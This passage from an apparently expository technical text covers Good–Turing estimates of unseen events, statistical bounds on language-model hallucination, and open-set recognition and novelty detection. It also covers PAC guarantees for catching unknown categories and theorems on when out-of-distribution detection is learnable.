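We can estimate how likely the next observation is to be something new without listing what it might be. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It estimates the *missing mass*, the total probability of all the kinds of event that have not yet occurred.

Let pᵢ be the unknown probability of kind i. After n independent observations, kind i is still unseen with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is:

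Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The probability that kind i has turned up exactly once is n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, because the one occurrence could have come at any of n points. Let N₁ be the number of kinds seen exactly once. Its expected value divided by n is:

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only in the exponent, and their values differ by less than 1/n. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the missing mass is therefore N₁/n.

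We can see why it works by treating one observation in the log as if it had come last. That observation would have been new exactly when its kind appears nowhere else in the log, so the share of observations that would have been new is the share whose kind occurs only once.

Suppose a delivery robot has logged 10,000 events, and 200 kinds of event appear only once each. The Good–Turing estimate gives the next event a 200/10,000 chance, or about 2%, of being a kind the robot has never logged. Nobody had to imagine those kinds or assign them separate probabilities. This is the best available answer to McCarthy's objection and a reasonable way to set the prior probability of "something else".

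The estimate has a margin of error. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) uses an upper bound: with probability 1 − δ, the missing mass is at most N₁/n + √(3 ln(3/δ)/n). For the robot, the bound is about 5.5% at 95% confidence. The bound matters most when no kind of event appears exactly once in a log, because the estimate is then zero even though new kinds of event may still be possible.

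### The same conditions and a fixed way of counting

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) bases the estimate on the assumptions that samples are drawn independently from one distribution and that this distribution is defined over a given set. Unmodeled situations can violate both assumptions.

The 2% estimate assumes that conditions stay the same. If the robot logged its 10,000 events in summer, the estimate applies to more summer days. In the first snowfall, the chance of something new could be far higher, and nothing in the log would show it. The estimate also assumes that events are independent, but one burst water main can cause a dozen new kinds of event in an afternoon.

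The second assumption is that somebody has already fixed a rule for deciding when two events are of the same kind. If the log includes the exact time of each event, every event is unique, and the estimated chance that the next one will be of a new kind is 100%. If the log records only "delivered" and "not delivered", and both have happened many times, the estimate is zero. The engineer has to choose a level of detail between these extremes, and the estimate depends on that choice.

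The counting rule also does not account for missing variables. A hospital that logs infections by species can estimate how often it will encounter a new species, but the estimate does not cover anything the log has no column for. One could count how often engineers have had to add a column, but such additions are rare, and each one changes the system, so the assumption of constant conditions is hard to defend.

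Even when both assumptions hold, the estimate gives only the total probability of new kinds. The robot's 2% might consist of thousands of harmless oddities or include something that kills a pedestrian. Knowing how often new kinds occur also doesn't enable a robot to recognize one when it arrives.

### Birthdays that appear once

Kalai and Vempala applied the missing mass to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A model *hallucinates* when it produces a plausible falsehood. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

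The paper's example is birthdays. Einstein's appears in many texts, so a model can learn it. Other people's may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, and many never appear. No pattern connects a name with a date, so a model cannot work out a birthday it hasn't seen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text, to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

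The Good–Turing estimate uses the share of people's birthdays that appear only once in the training data to estimate how often birthdays absent from that data will come up. A base model learns to match the overall statistics of its data, so it produces specific dates for these unseen birthdays at about that rate. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of these guesses are false.

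The theorem assumes that each question's correct answer is random and unrelated to the others. Let *sr* be the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples N. Let E be the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, roughly how far the model's confidence departs from the statistics of the data. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates, a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, the error rate is at least about 18%. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 0.9, so the bound is useless. For large data sets the bound is close to the best possible, because a calibrated algorithm described by Kalai and colleagues has an error rate barely above *sr*.

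*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) supports the relationship with simulations in which hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the models less calibrated and halved hallucination in some cases, which is consistent with the δ in the formula.

This limit applies to a particular way of training and does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucination is not inevitable for language models either, because they can abstain when they are uncertain. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer each of 4,326 questions twice and abstain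 if the answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers.

Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination if the model still doesn't abstain. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that if true statements are rare and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, any model that sometimes produces statements absent from its training data will very probably hallucinate. A model that spreads its guesses widely will mostly produce false statements, and one that concentrates on a few has no way to tell which are true.

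That last condition suits birthdays but not science, where some untested ideas are much more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that it leaves almost no room for discovery. They replace it with a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a moderate chance of being true. If that chance is one in two, a model makes on average one discovery for every hallucination on the frontier. If it is one in ten, the model makes one discovery for every nine hallucinations. In experiments on materials and on DNA sequences that regulate genes, models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once.

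These models searched a very large space, but people had defined its form in advance. In the materials task, the models proposed chemical formulas with specified properties, and a proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a formula in a test set from after the models' training. The space of possible formulas already included those that nobody had written down. Similarly, a language model can assign a probability to almost any sentence, including one about a sea monster swallowing a rowboat, so McCarthy's missing sample space in a sense already exists. But a base model gives the probability that the sentence occurs in text, which differs from the probability of the event because sea monsters are far more common in stories than in real life.

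## How can a classifier recognize something that belongs to none of its categories?

An engineer can use a Good–Turing estimate to predict that about 2% of a robot's next events will be of a new kind, but not which ones. To identify those events, the system has to decide whether each input fits any of its categories. Researchers call this task *open-category classification*, or open-set recognition. An input from a category that was absent from the training data is an *alien*.

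Dietterich describes a classifier that failed because it couldn't recognize things outside its categories. Biologists can judge the health of a stream from its insects, because the mix of species depends on which pollutants have been in the water. Entomologists collected 100 specimens of each of 54 kinds of insect, and computer scientists trained a classifier on photographs of them. It was right about 90% of the time on specimens of those 54 kinds. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects, the world has about 76,000, and a net also brings up leaves and trash. The classifier assigned everything it was shown to one of its 54 kinds, so nobody could trust the counts.

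In 2011 the researchers estimated that a simple rejection rule, set so that its two error rates were equal, would miss 20% of the aliens and wrongly reject 20% of the familiar insects. In a catch of 900 familiar insects and 100 aliens, it would let through 20 aliens and reject 180 familiar insects. Dietterich judged the classifier unusable until somebody solved this problem.

### Why a leaf can be 98% mayfly

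A neural network classifier first turns an image into a list of features, z₁, z₂ and so on, which are numbers measuring how strongly various patterns appear in it. For each class k, it multiplies the features by weights it learned in training and adds them up. The total is the *logit* of that class:

ℓₖ = Σⱼ wⱼₖ zⱼ

A formula named softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

P(class k) = exp(ℓₖ) / Σₘ exp(ℓₘ)

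The calculation assumes domain closure because the sum in the denominator includes only the known classes, so their probabilities always add up to one.

Suppose a small version of the insect classifier has three classes. A clear photograph of a mayfly gets logits of 10 for mayfly, 6 for stonefly and 5 for caddisfly, and softmax gives mayfly a probability of 97.6%. A dead leaf gets logits of 3, −1 and −2. Each is seven points lower than the mayfly's, but softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, which are the same, so it again gives mayfly a probability of 97.6%. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which is the only sign here that something is wrong.

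A programmer could add a 55th class for "everything else" and train it on leaves, trash and some other insects. This helps with leaves and trash, but no collection of examples covers every way something can fall outside the 54 insect classes. *Toward Open Set Recognition*, by Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, quotes two earlier researchers' remark that "each negative example is negative in its own way".

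### Uncertain is not unknown

A classifier can reject any image whose highest probability falls below some cutoff, such as 80%. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that this helps somewhat but does not meet the formal definition of open-set recognition. The leaf, for example, would pass any reasonable cutoff.

The cutoff also rejects images that belong to known classes. *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2021) lists several reasons why a classifier may be unreliable on an image. The image may lie near the boundary between two classes, people may have labeled similar images inconsistently, or the training data may have included few similar images. The list treats an unseen class as a separate reason. A blurred photograph that could show either of two known kinds of stonefly deserves low confidence, even though it belongs to a known class.

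Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) write in *Learning and the Unknown* that "uncertain is not unknown", and that unknown inputs need not look uncertain to the system. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates both points with a network that was trained to read handwritten digits and then given pictures of clothes. Its confidence was very high for some of the clothes and very low for some of the digits. A cutoff strict enough to reject all the clothes would also reject many digits.

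### The space far from any example

Scheirer and colleagues looked for the cause in the shape of the region that a classifier assigns to each class. The classifier treats each image as a point in a space whose axes are the image's features. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier at the time, separates dogs from other animals with a flat boundary and labels everything on one side a dog. That side extends infinitely, and most of it is far from any dog in the training data. In their illustration, a raccoon falls in this distant area, so the classifier labels it a dog.

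They call the region far from all the training examples *open space*, and in 2013 they gave a measure of the danger. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier accepts a point as a dog and 0 elsewhere. Let O be open space, and let S be a large ball that contains both O and the training examples of dogs. The *open-space risk* is:

R(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Open-space risk is the share of a classifier's accepted region that is far from any real examples. If a classifier accepts an area of 200 units as "dog" and only 20 of them are near real examples, its open-space risk is 180/200, or 90%. Shrinking the accepted area to 25 units that include the same 20 lowers the risk to 5/25, or 20%.

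A classifier could reduce its open-space risk to zero by accepting only its training images, but then it would recognize no new dogs. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimize the sum of open-space risk and ordinary error on the training data, with a constant that sets the balance between them. Their method adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first, so the class occupies the slab between them instead of half of space.

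Open-space risk measures volume, which is the best one can do without knowing where the aliens will fall. A classifier with a risk of 1% can still fail often if a common alien species falls in that 1%. An alien may also fall outside open space. If two species differ only in the underside of the abdomen and the photographs show only the back, the new species will fall among the examples of the known one, and no boundary will separate them.

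### Reject, label, learn

Rejection leaves a pile of unidentified specimens, and somebody has to do something with it. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, define a cycle with three steps:

1. The classifier assigns each input to a known class or gives it the label 0, for "unknown".
2. People examine the inputs labeled 0 and sort them into new classes.
3. The system learns the new classes and adds them to its list without retraining from scratch.

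They also proved that a classifier can keep its open-space risk as low as desired if its score for each class falls steadily with distance from the training examples and it rejects low scores. They warn that this result does not justify every method with a rejection threshold, since softmax scores, for instance, do not always fall with distance. At the threshold where the risk reaches zero, the classifier may recognize little beyond its training examples.

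New concepts enter the system in the second step, which depended on people in 2014 but is becoming easier to automate. *MOSLD-Bench* (2026) asks a language model to count and name the new topics in a batch of texts, given a list of known ones. *CODE* (2026) uses a test in which a detector learns the more common half of a dataset's classes, has to notice objects from the rarer half, and then learns those classes too.

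In tests like these, the "unknown" classes are ones that people labeled and then hid from the detector, because it can't be scored on objects that no one has identified. The cycle also adds only categories, so it cannot supply a missing variable.

### A guaranteed detection rate

A biologist can't tell from any of this what fraction of aliens (specimens that belong to none of the known categories) a detector will catch. The usual practice is to choose a threshold that rejects, say, 5% of known specimens, which is easy because there are plenty of examples. For safety, the important figure is the share of aliens the detector misses, but by definition there are no labeled aliens to measure it with.

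Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) found a way around this in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Their method needs two datasets. The clean set contains only known categories. The mixed set is an unlabeled sample from the field, in which a fraction α are aliens. The method also needs an anomaly detector, a program that gives higher scores to stranger-looking specimens.

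Let F₀(x) be the share of known specimens with a score of x or less, Fₐ(x) the same share for aliens, and Fₘ(x) the share for the mixture. Since the mixture consists of the other two:

Fₘ(x) = (1 − α)F₀(x) + αFₐ(x)

Rearranging this gives the aliens' scores without anyone having identified an alien:

Fₐ(x) = (Fₘ(x) − (1 − α)F₀(x)) / α

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the anomaly score of every specimen in both sets.
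2. Use the clean set to estimate F₀ and the mixed set to estimate Fₘ.
3. Calculate Fₐ from the formula.
4. Choose the highest threshold at which Fₐ is at most q, the share of aliens the user is willing to miss, and raise an alarm for every specimen that scores above it.

For example, a field sample might contain 1,000 specimens, 100 of them aliens, so that α is 0.1. If 95% of the clean specimens and 860 of the field specimens score at or below some threshold, the 900 known specimens in the field sample should account for 855 of those 860, which leaves five aliens. Flagging specimens above that threshold therefore misses 5% of the aliens and raises false alarms for 5% of the known insects.

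The example also shows why the method needs so much data. If chance had put 865 specimens below the score instead of 860, the method would have estimated ten missed aliens instead of five. The formula divides by α, so an error of half a percentage point in Fₘ becomes an error of five points in Fₐ.

### How much data the guarantee takes

Let ε be the error the user will tolerate in the estimate of Fₐ, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. Liu and colleagues proved that if each of the two sets contains n independent specimens and

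n > ½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)²

then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the threshold catches at least 1 − q − ε of the aliens.

The proof uses a known limit on how much a curve estimated from n samples can differ from the true curve. If the estimates of F₀ and Fₘ are each within εα/(2 − α) of the truth, the error in the estimate of Fₐ is at most ε. The rest of the formula gives a number of samples that makes both estimates this accurate.

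For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and an error (ε) of 0.05, the theorem requires about 7,900 specimens in each set if half the field sample are aliens, about 315,500 if one in ten are, and about 34.6 million if one in a hundred are. For comparison, the original insect classifier was trained on 5,400 specimens. With q also at 0.05, these sample sizes guarantee that the detector catches 90% of aliens. A user could guarantee 95% by setting both q and ε to 0.025, but this quadruples the numbers, to about 1.26 million specimens in each set when one in ten are aliens.

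In practice, Liu and colleagues needed much less data than the theorem requires. They tested the method on artificial data with a target of catching 98% of aliens. With 100 examples in each set and a single alien in the mixed set, it caught 71% on average. With 10,000 examples in each set and 10% aliens in the mixed set, it caught 97.5%. Guaranteeing that rate under the theorem would have required about 860,000 examples. On six benchmark datasets, the method raised false alarms for 3.6% to 26.9% of known examples, and it came close to its target of 95% detection on the larger ones. It raised more false alarms on two image datasets.

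The guarantee limits missed aliens but not false alarms, so it holds even when the anomaly detector is too poor for the classifier to be useful. If the anomaly scores were random, for example, the algorithm could catch 95% of the aliens only by raising an alarm for 95% of all inputs.

### Closed again, one level up

The user has to know α, or at least an upper bound on it. Suppose the scientists in the example believe 12% of the catch are aliens when the true figure is 10%. At the same score, the formula gives (0.86 − 0.88 × 0.95)/0.12, or 20% missed, so the algorithm chooses a lower threshold. The guarantee still holds, but there are more false alarms. In the experiments, overstating α by at most one percentage point raised the false alarm rate by between 1 and 34 points. If the scientists believe the figure is 8%, the formula gives a negative number of missed aliens, the algorithm sets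 the threshold too high, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The Good–Turing estimate cannot supply α from the training data here. The entomologists collected exactly 100 specimens of each kind, so no kind appears only once and the estimate is zero. An expert could instead count the aliens in a random part of the field sample. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) tried nine ways of estimating α from the two datasets alone in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*. Several worked well enough to be useful, but an estimate may be too low, so a guarantee that relies on one may fail.

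The other, more important assumption is that future aliens come from the same distribution as the aliens in the mixed set. The proportion of aliens may change from one stream to the next, but the mix of kinds among them must stay the same. If the field sample came from streams with twelve unfamiliar species and a thirteenth arrives next year with a shipment of plants, the theorem does not cover the new species. Liu and colleagues accept this assumption for insect surveys but say it is wrong wherever an adversary chooses the aliens.

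The method therefore gives up the assumption that all specimens belong to known categories, and replaces it with the assumption that all aliens resemble those already in the sample. This is a real gain, because the second assumption is often true when the first is plainly false. It is still a closed-world assumption, now about the kinds of surprise instead of the kinds of insect. (Whether any method could do without such an assumption is a question for impossibility theorems.)

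### Elephants with wings

The theorem does not explain how the anomaly detector works. When the measurements are simple, a new kind of object can be detected because its features are unusual and lie far from those of the training examples. For example, in a famous dataset of iris flowers, one of the three species has much shorter petals than the other two, so it stands out on a graph.

Deep networks mostly fail to recognize inputs that belong to none of their categories. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) plotted the features of images from known and novel classes. The known classes formed clusters away from the center, while most novel images stayed near it. Novel images also activated fewer features. At one threshold for strong activation, images of known classes activated about ten features on average, and novel images about six.

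Dietterich and Guyer concluded that networks detect only the absence of what is familiar, not novelty itself. A network trained without images of elephants may give an elephant low scores because the elephant's head does not activate the features that the network learned for other animals' heads, not because the network detects the trunk and tusks.

They tested the idea on photographs in which someone had outlined the main object. They replaced the object with a heavily blurred copy and left the background sharp, so any feature that changed had to depend on the object. They then examined which features had lowered the highest logit in 857 images of classes the network had not seen, such as cats and buses. Nearly all the variation came from features that normally respond to a known object and raise the logit for its class. In the image with the lowest score, these features accounted for about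 83% of the drop. Features that respond to something in the picture and lower a class's logit could have served as novelty detectors, but they contributed almost nothing.

The hypothesis also predicts that the highest logit should detect novel images well, because it measures how many of one class's familiar features are present. The Mahalanobis distance should do worse, because it uses all the features to measure how far an image lies from the center of each class. The table gives the probability that a detector ranks a random novel image as more novel than a random known one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

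| Images | Highest logit | Highest softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6 known classes, 4 novel) | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 (10 known, 10 novel) | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNet, easy (1,000 known, 1,000 novel) | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, hard (1,000 known, 1,000 novel) | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

These figures are several years old, but the pattern fits the hypothesis. Two other predictions also held. The first was that hiding a familiar object makes it look novel, and blurring the known objects reduced the score on the outlined photographs from 0.67 to 0.54. The second was that training on more classes helps. When the CIFAR-100 network learned 80 extra classes along with its own ten, its score rose from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the detector did not use the extra classes' logits.

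The evidence for this kind of score is good, though part of it follows almost directly from how the score is calculated. The highest logit is a weighted sum of features, so a low value has to come from missing positive terms or extra negative ones. Researchers have found that missing positive terms are almost always the cause.

A detector that looks only for the absence of familiar features ignores any unfamiliar ones. Dietterich's example is an elephant with wings. All the elephant features are present, so a network trained to recognize elephants gives the image a high familiarity score, and the wings don't lower it. The same happens when a picture contains a familiar object beside an unfamiliar one, though in that case an engineer can have the system locate the objects first and score each separately.

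MYCIN's cholera patient resembled the elephant with wings. Everything the program could represent about the case was familiar, so a familiarity detector would not have raised an alarm.

To notice the wings, a system needs some record of which features normally occur together. For example, a rain gauge blocked by dust reports no rain, which is also the most common correct reading, so the reading doesn't look odd on its own. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, compares each gauge with its neighbors, so a dry reading during a storm stands out. The existing methods struggled when a large cluster of gauges failed together, as could happen after a dust storm, and methods that analyzed all the gauges at once did better. Such comparisons still require someone to know that rain at one station is related to rain at the next. Tematelewo also notes that most vision systems handle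 only one type of novelty, so a system built to detect strange objects may fail when the lighting changes.

### Models without a fixed list

Vision-language models weaken the original problem, because they learn from images paired with text and can compare a picture with any phrase. A user can add a 55th insect by typing its name. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) therefore argues that a concept's absence from a list of classes no longer shows that a model cannot recognize it. The paper counts a concept as recognized if the match between the image and the concept's name exceeds a threshold set for that model. Under this definition, one model may recognize a concept that another does not.

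Giving such a model a list and taking the best match restores the closed-world assumption. Aliens that look like a listed class are the hardest to recognize. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which a classifier confidently mistakes a new category for a very similar old one. *The Finer the Better* (2025) reports the same weakness in vision-language models. Most aliens in the insect survey are other insects, so they usually resemble a listed class closely.

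Models that write their answers can also give answers outside the list of classes they are told to use. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) measured how often several models did this. One of them, LLaVA-OV, scored about 53% against corrected labels when every answer off the list counted as wrong, and about 63% when the test replaced such answers with the nearest class on the list. The replacement made almost no difference for InternVL3.5. The models gave answers off the list more often when the corrected labels did not include the image's original label, so some of these answers may have been better than the original label.

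For a model that can answer in words, declining a question that the picture cannot settle is the equivalent of rejecting an input that fits no known category. *MMOOC* (2026) tests this and concludes that reliable refusal in open-ended conversation "remains far from solved". Strong models did well on questions with a false premise or missing background knowledge, but worse when the spatial or physical situation was unclear. Several models also refused correctly without seeing the picture, so they must have been relying on the wording or refusing very often. A high score therefore does not prove that a model detected what was missing from the image.

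Results can be much better in a narrow task. *CAPTA* (2026) identifies which language model is running behind a software agent. With 20 models on its list and five left off, it flagged 89.9% of the unlisted models at a setting meant to reject 5% of the listed ones. However, the five were chosen at random from the same 25, so they were about as similar to the listed models as those were to each other. The experiment does not show whether a model of an unfamiliar design would be easier or harder to flag. *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Directions* (Wang, 2025) finds that most methods in the field still rely on thresholds that work in practice but have no formal guarantee.

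### A default of declining to answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from October 2024. Anthropic's researchers found it by tracing how the model's internal features influence each other. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model had no reason to recognize, it replied with an apology that it could find no record of him. When they used it as a base model, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball".

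In the version of the model that answers users, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default when a user asks a question. An unfamiliar name makes these features more active. If the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for Jordan activate a second group of features, for known people and known answers. This second group suppresses the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball."

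To check this, Lindsey and colleagues turned up the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they turned the features down during the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

This reverses the default of an image classifier, which always names a class unless someone adds a rule for rejecting. It is closer to the rule that the school bus may cross the railway line only with proof that no train is coming. But the evidence that lifts the default is again familiarity, which can be with the wrong thing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The features for a known person were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers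 turned down the known-person features far enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their own team. The model recognized Karpathy's name but lacked information about his papers, and that gap had no effect on the score, just as the elephant's wings had none.

Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about the account. Their method gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the interventions had to be strong to have interesting effects. One intervention, turning up the "unknown name" features, failed to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. A later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, reports that asking the model to play a child increased the activity of an "I don't know" feature for a question it could normally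 answer. Using that feature to detect missing knowledge would therefore produce false alarms whenever the model was playing someone who knew less than it did.

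## Is there a proof that novelty cannot always be detected?

The 2018 guarantee for detecting aliens requires a field sample that already contains some, and it assumes that future aliens will resemble them. Theorists have also proved that no method that learns only from familiar examples can detect novelty in every case, though they have identified extra assumptions under which some work.

### What it means to learn detection

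A learner receives *n* examples drawn independently from a familiar distribution, D_in. From these it produces a detector, which accepts or rejects any input. In use, a fraction α of the inputs come from another distribution, D_out, which the learner has never sampled. The detector's *risk* is its overall error rate:

R = (1 − α) × (share of familiar inputs rejected) + α × (share of aliens accepted)

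Call each pair of distributions a *world*. The learner knows which worlds are possible but not which one it is in. Roughly, detection is *learnable* if a single method gets as close as we like to the lowest achievable risk in every possible world, given enough familiar examples. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 paper, make this precise. There must be an algorithm A and a sequence ε(n) that falls to zero, such that for every possible world D:

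E[R_D(A(S)) − inf R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n)

Here S is the sample of *n* examples, E is the average over samples, and inf R_D(h) is the lowest risk that any available detector h can reach. The definition therefore excludes errors that no available detector could avoid.

Ordinary classification, where the learner sees examples of every class, can meet this standard for any distribution as long as the available classifiers are not too flexible. The usual measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the classifiers can divide in every possible way. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of two, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one.

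### When familiar and novel inputs look the same

Suppose half the specimens of a known insect species are plain and half are spotted, while an alien species is always plain. If aliens make up 10% of the catch, the best policy is to accept everything, with a risk of 10%. If they make up 60%, rejecting plain specimens is better, with a risk of 20% instead of 60%. The training sample contains no aliens, so it looks the same in both cases, and any fixed policy will be far from the best in one of them.

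Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that must hold for detection to be learnable when α is unknown:

inf R = (1 − α) × inf R_in + α × inf R_out, for every α

R_in is the share of familiar inputs rejected, and R_out is the share of aliens accepted. The condition requires a single detector to nearly minimize both. In the insect example, accepting everything makes R_in zero and rejecting everything makes R_out zero, so the right-hand side is zero. With 10% aliens, the left-hand side is 0.1, so the condition fails. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is not learnable across all worlds unless every available detector divides the inputs the same way.

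Two kinds of input can overlap because nobody measured a variable that would separate them. If MYCIN's entries are identical for a patient who will survive two weeks of tetracycline and one who will not, no detector that reads only those entries can tell the two patients apart.

### A gap too small to notice

If familiar and novel inputs never coincide, a perfect detector exists, but Fang and colleagues proved that a learner often cannot find it. Detection is not learnable in this setting if the available detectors have a finite VC dimension, each input is rejected by at least one of them, and there is no limit to how many inputs a detector may accept. For a large enough fully connected neural network, detection is learnable in this setting if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

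Digital images meet that condition, but this helps little in practice. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels can take about 10²³⁶ forms. A learner could accept only pictures it had already seen, and its error on familiar pictures would then equal the missing mass, but it might never see enough pictures to make that error small.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that detection is not learnable even when the learner can choose any detector. Their proof holds even for a sensor whose readings are single numbers. In one world, familiar readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and novel readings are always 2. In another, the familiar readings leave a gap one millionth wide, and every novel reading falls at the same point inside it.

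A learner that draws 1,000 readings in the world without a gap has a 99.9% chance of drawing none from the place where the gap would be, so it will usually produce the same detector in both worlds. If that detector accepts readings in the gap, it accepts every alien in the second world. If it rejects them as a precaution, it has to do the same everywhere, because the gap could be anywhere, and so it rejects nearly all familiar readings in the first world.

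More data does not solve the problem, because the gap can always be smaller. Detection is *uniformly* learnable if one sample size, fixed in advance for a given accuracy, is enough in every possible world. It is *non-uniformly* learnable if the learner may keep sampling for as long as it needs, provided it eventually stops. Detection fails even this more lenient standard, because the learner must stop at some point in the world without a gap, and there is always another world whose gap is too small for it to have noticed by then.

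Garov and Chaudhuri proved that for every learner there is a world in which its expected risk is at least α(1 − α), where α is the proportion of aliens. With 10% aliens, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% risk of a detector that never raises an alarm.

### A known distance

Suppose an engineer knows that every alien reading is more than 0.01 away from every possible familiar one. The learner can then accept every reading within 0.01 of one it has seen, without ever accepting an alien reading.

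The detector may still reject some familiar readings. The range from 0 to 1 can be divided into 100 cells of width 0.01. One sample in a cell makes the detector accept the whole cell, so it can wrongly reject readings only in empty cells. With 1,000 samples drawn uniformly at random, the chance that any cell is empty is below 0.5%. If the familiar readings can follow any distribution between 0 and 1, Garov and Chaudhuri's argument gives a sample size of about 76,000 for 95% confidence that the detector rejects at most 1% of them.

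The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Ten measurements with 100 steps each give 10²⁰ cells, so a problem that is learnable in theory can need more data than anyone could collect. The assumed distance between aliens and familiar readings must also be correct. If the true distance is only 0.005, the detector will accept many aliens, and the training data will contain no sign of the mistake.

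An assumption of smoothness can replace a known distance. The sharp-edged gap was possible because the density of familiar readings could drop from 1 to 0 at a single point. If the density can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, the drop must span at least 0.1. A gap then has a wide dip around it, which 1,000 readings would probably reveal. The learner can estimate the density and accept only the regions where it is high enough. A smooth density for the aliens is also enough, because few aliens can then lie very close to a familiar reading.

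### No free lunch

Even when the distance is known, no sample size fixed in advance is enough if the familiar inputs can be spread over an unlimited range. Garov and Chaudhuri show this with a version of the *no-free-lunch theorem*, the result that no method is better than all others on every possible problem.

Suppose a learner faces 300 widely spaced points, 200 familiar and 100 novel, and does not know which are which. It draws 100 familiar examples, so it sees at most 100 of the familiar points. It cannot tell the remaining familiar points, of which there are at least 100, from the 100 novel ones. If it accepts all the points it hasn't seen, it accepts every novel point, for a risk of α. If it rejects them all, it rejects at least half the familiar points, for a risk of at least (1 − α)/2. Averaged over all possible arrangements of familiar and novel points, no learner can get below the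 smaller of these two numbers. The same problem arises for a learner that draws more examples if the number of points grows in proportion.

The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's main results. All but the known distance also assume that familiar and novel inputs never overlap.

| What the learner may assume | Learnable if it decides when to stop sampling? | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance? |
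|---|---|---|
| No overlap, and nothing more | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between familiar and novel inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of known size |
| One of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of known size |
| The familiar inputs fill a convex region | Not with two or more measurements | Not with two or more measurements |
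| A convex region, and the familiar inputs have a density | Yes | Not with two or more measurements |

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. When each input is a single measurement, a convex region is an interval, and the learner can accept everything between the lowest and highest readings it has seen. When each input has two measurements, the familiar inputs might lie almost entirely on the edge of a circle. Connecting the points in a finite sample then gives a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so the detector rejects nearly every new familiar input. Requiring the distribution of familiar inputs to have a density rules this out, because probability can then no longer concentrate on an edge.

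### Elephants and non-elephants

In 1984 Leslie Valiant, who founded this branch of learning theory, remarked that it may be reasonable to discuss the distribution of the attributes of elephants, but "we may prefer not discussing the distribution of the attributes of non-elephants". In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study learners that see only positive examples, such as the elephants here, and note that novelty detection can be viewed as this kind of learning.

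The learner starts with a collection of candidate regions, one of which is the true familiar region. It can safely accept any point that lies in every candidate containing the whole sample. If the candidates are intervals, these are the points from the lowest reading to the highest. Theorists already knew that this method works exactly when the regions formed by intersecting finitely many candidates have a finite VC dimension.

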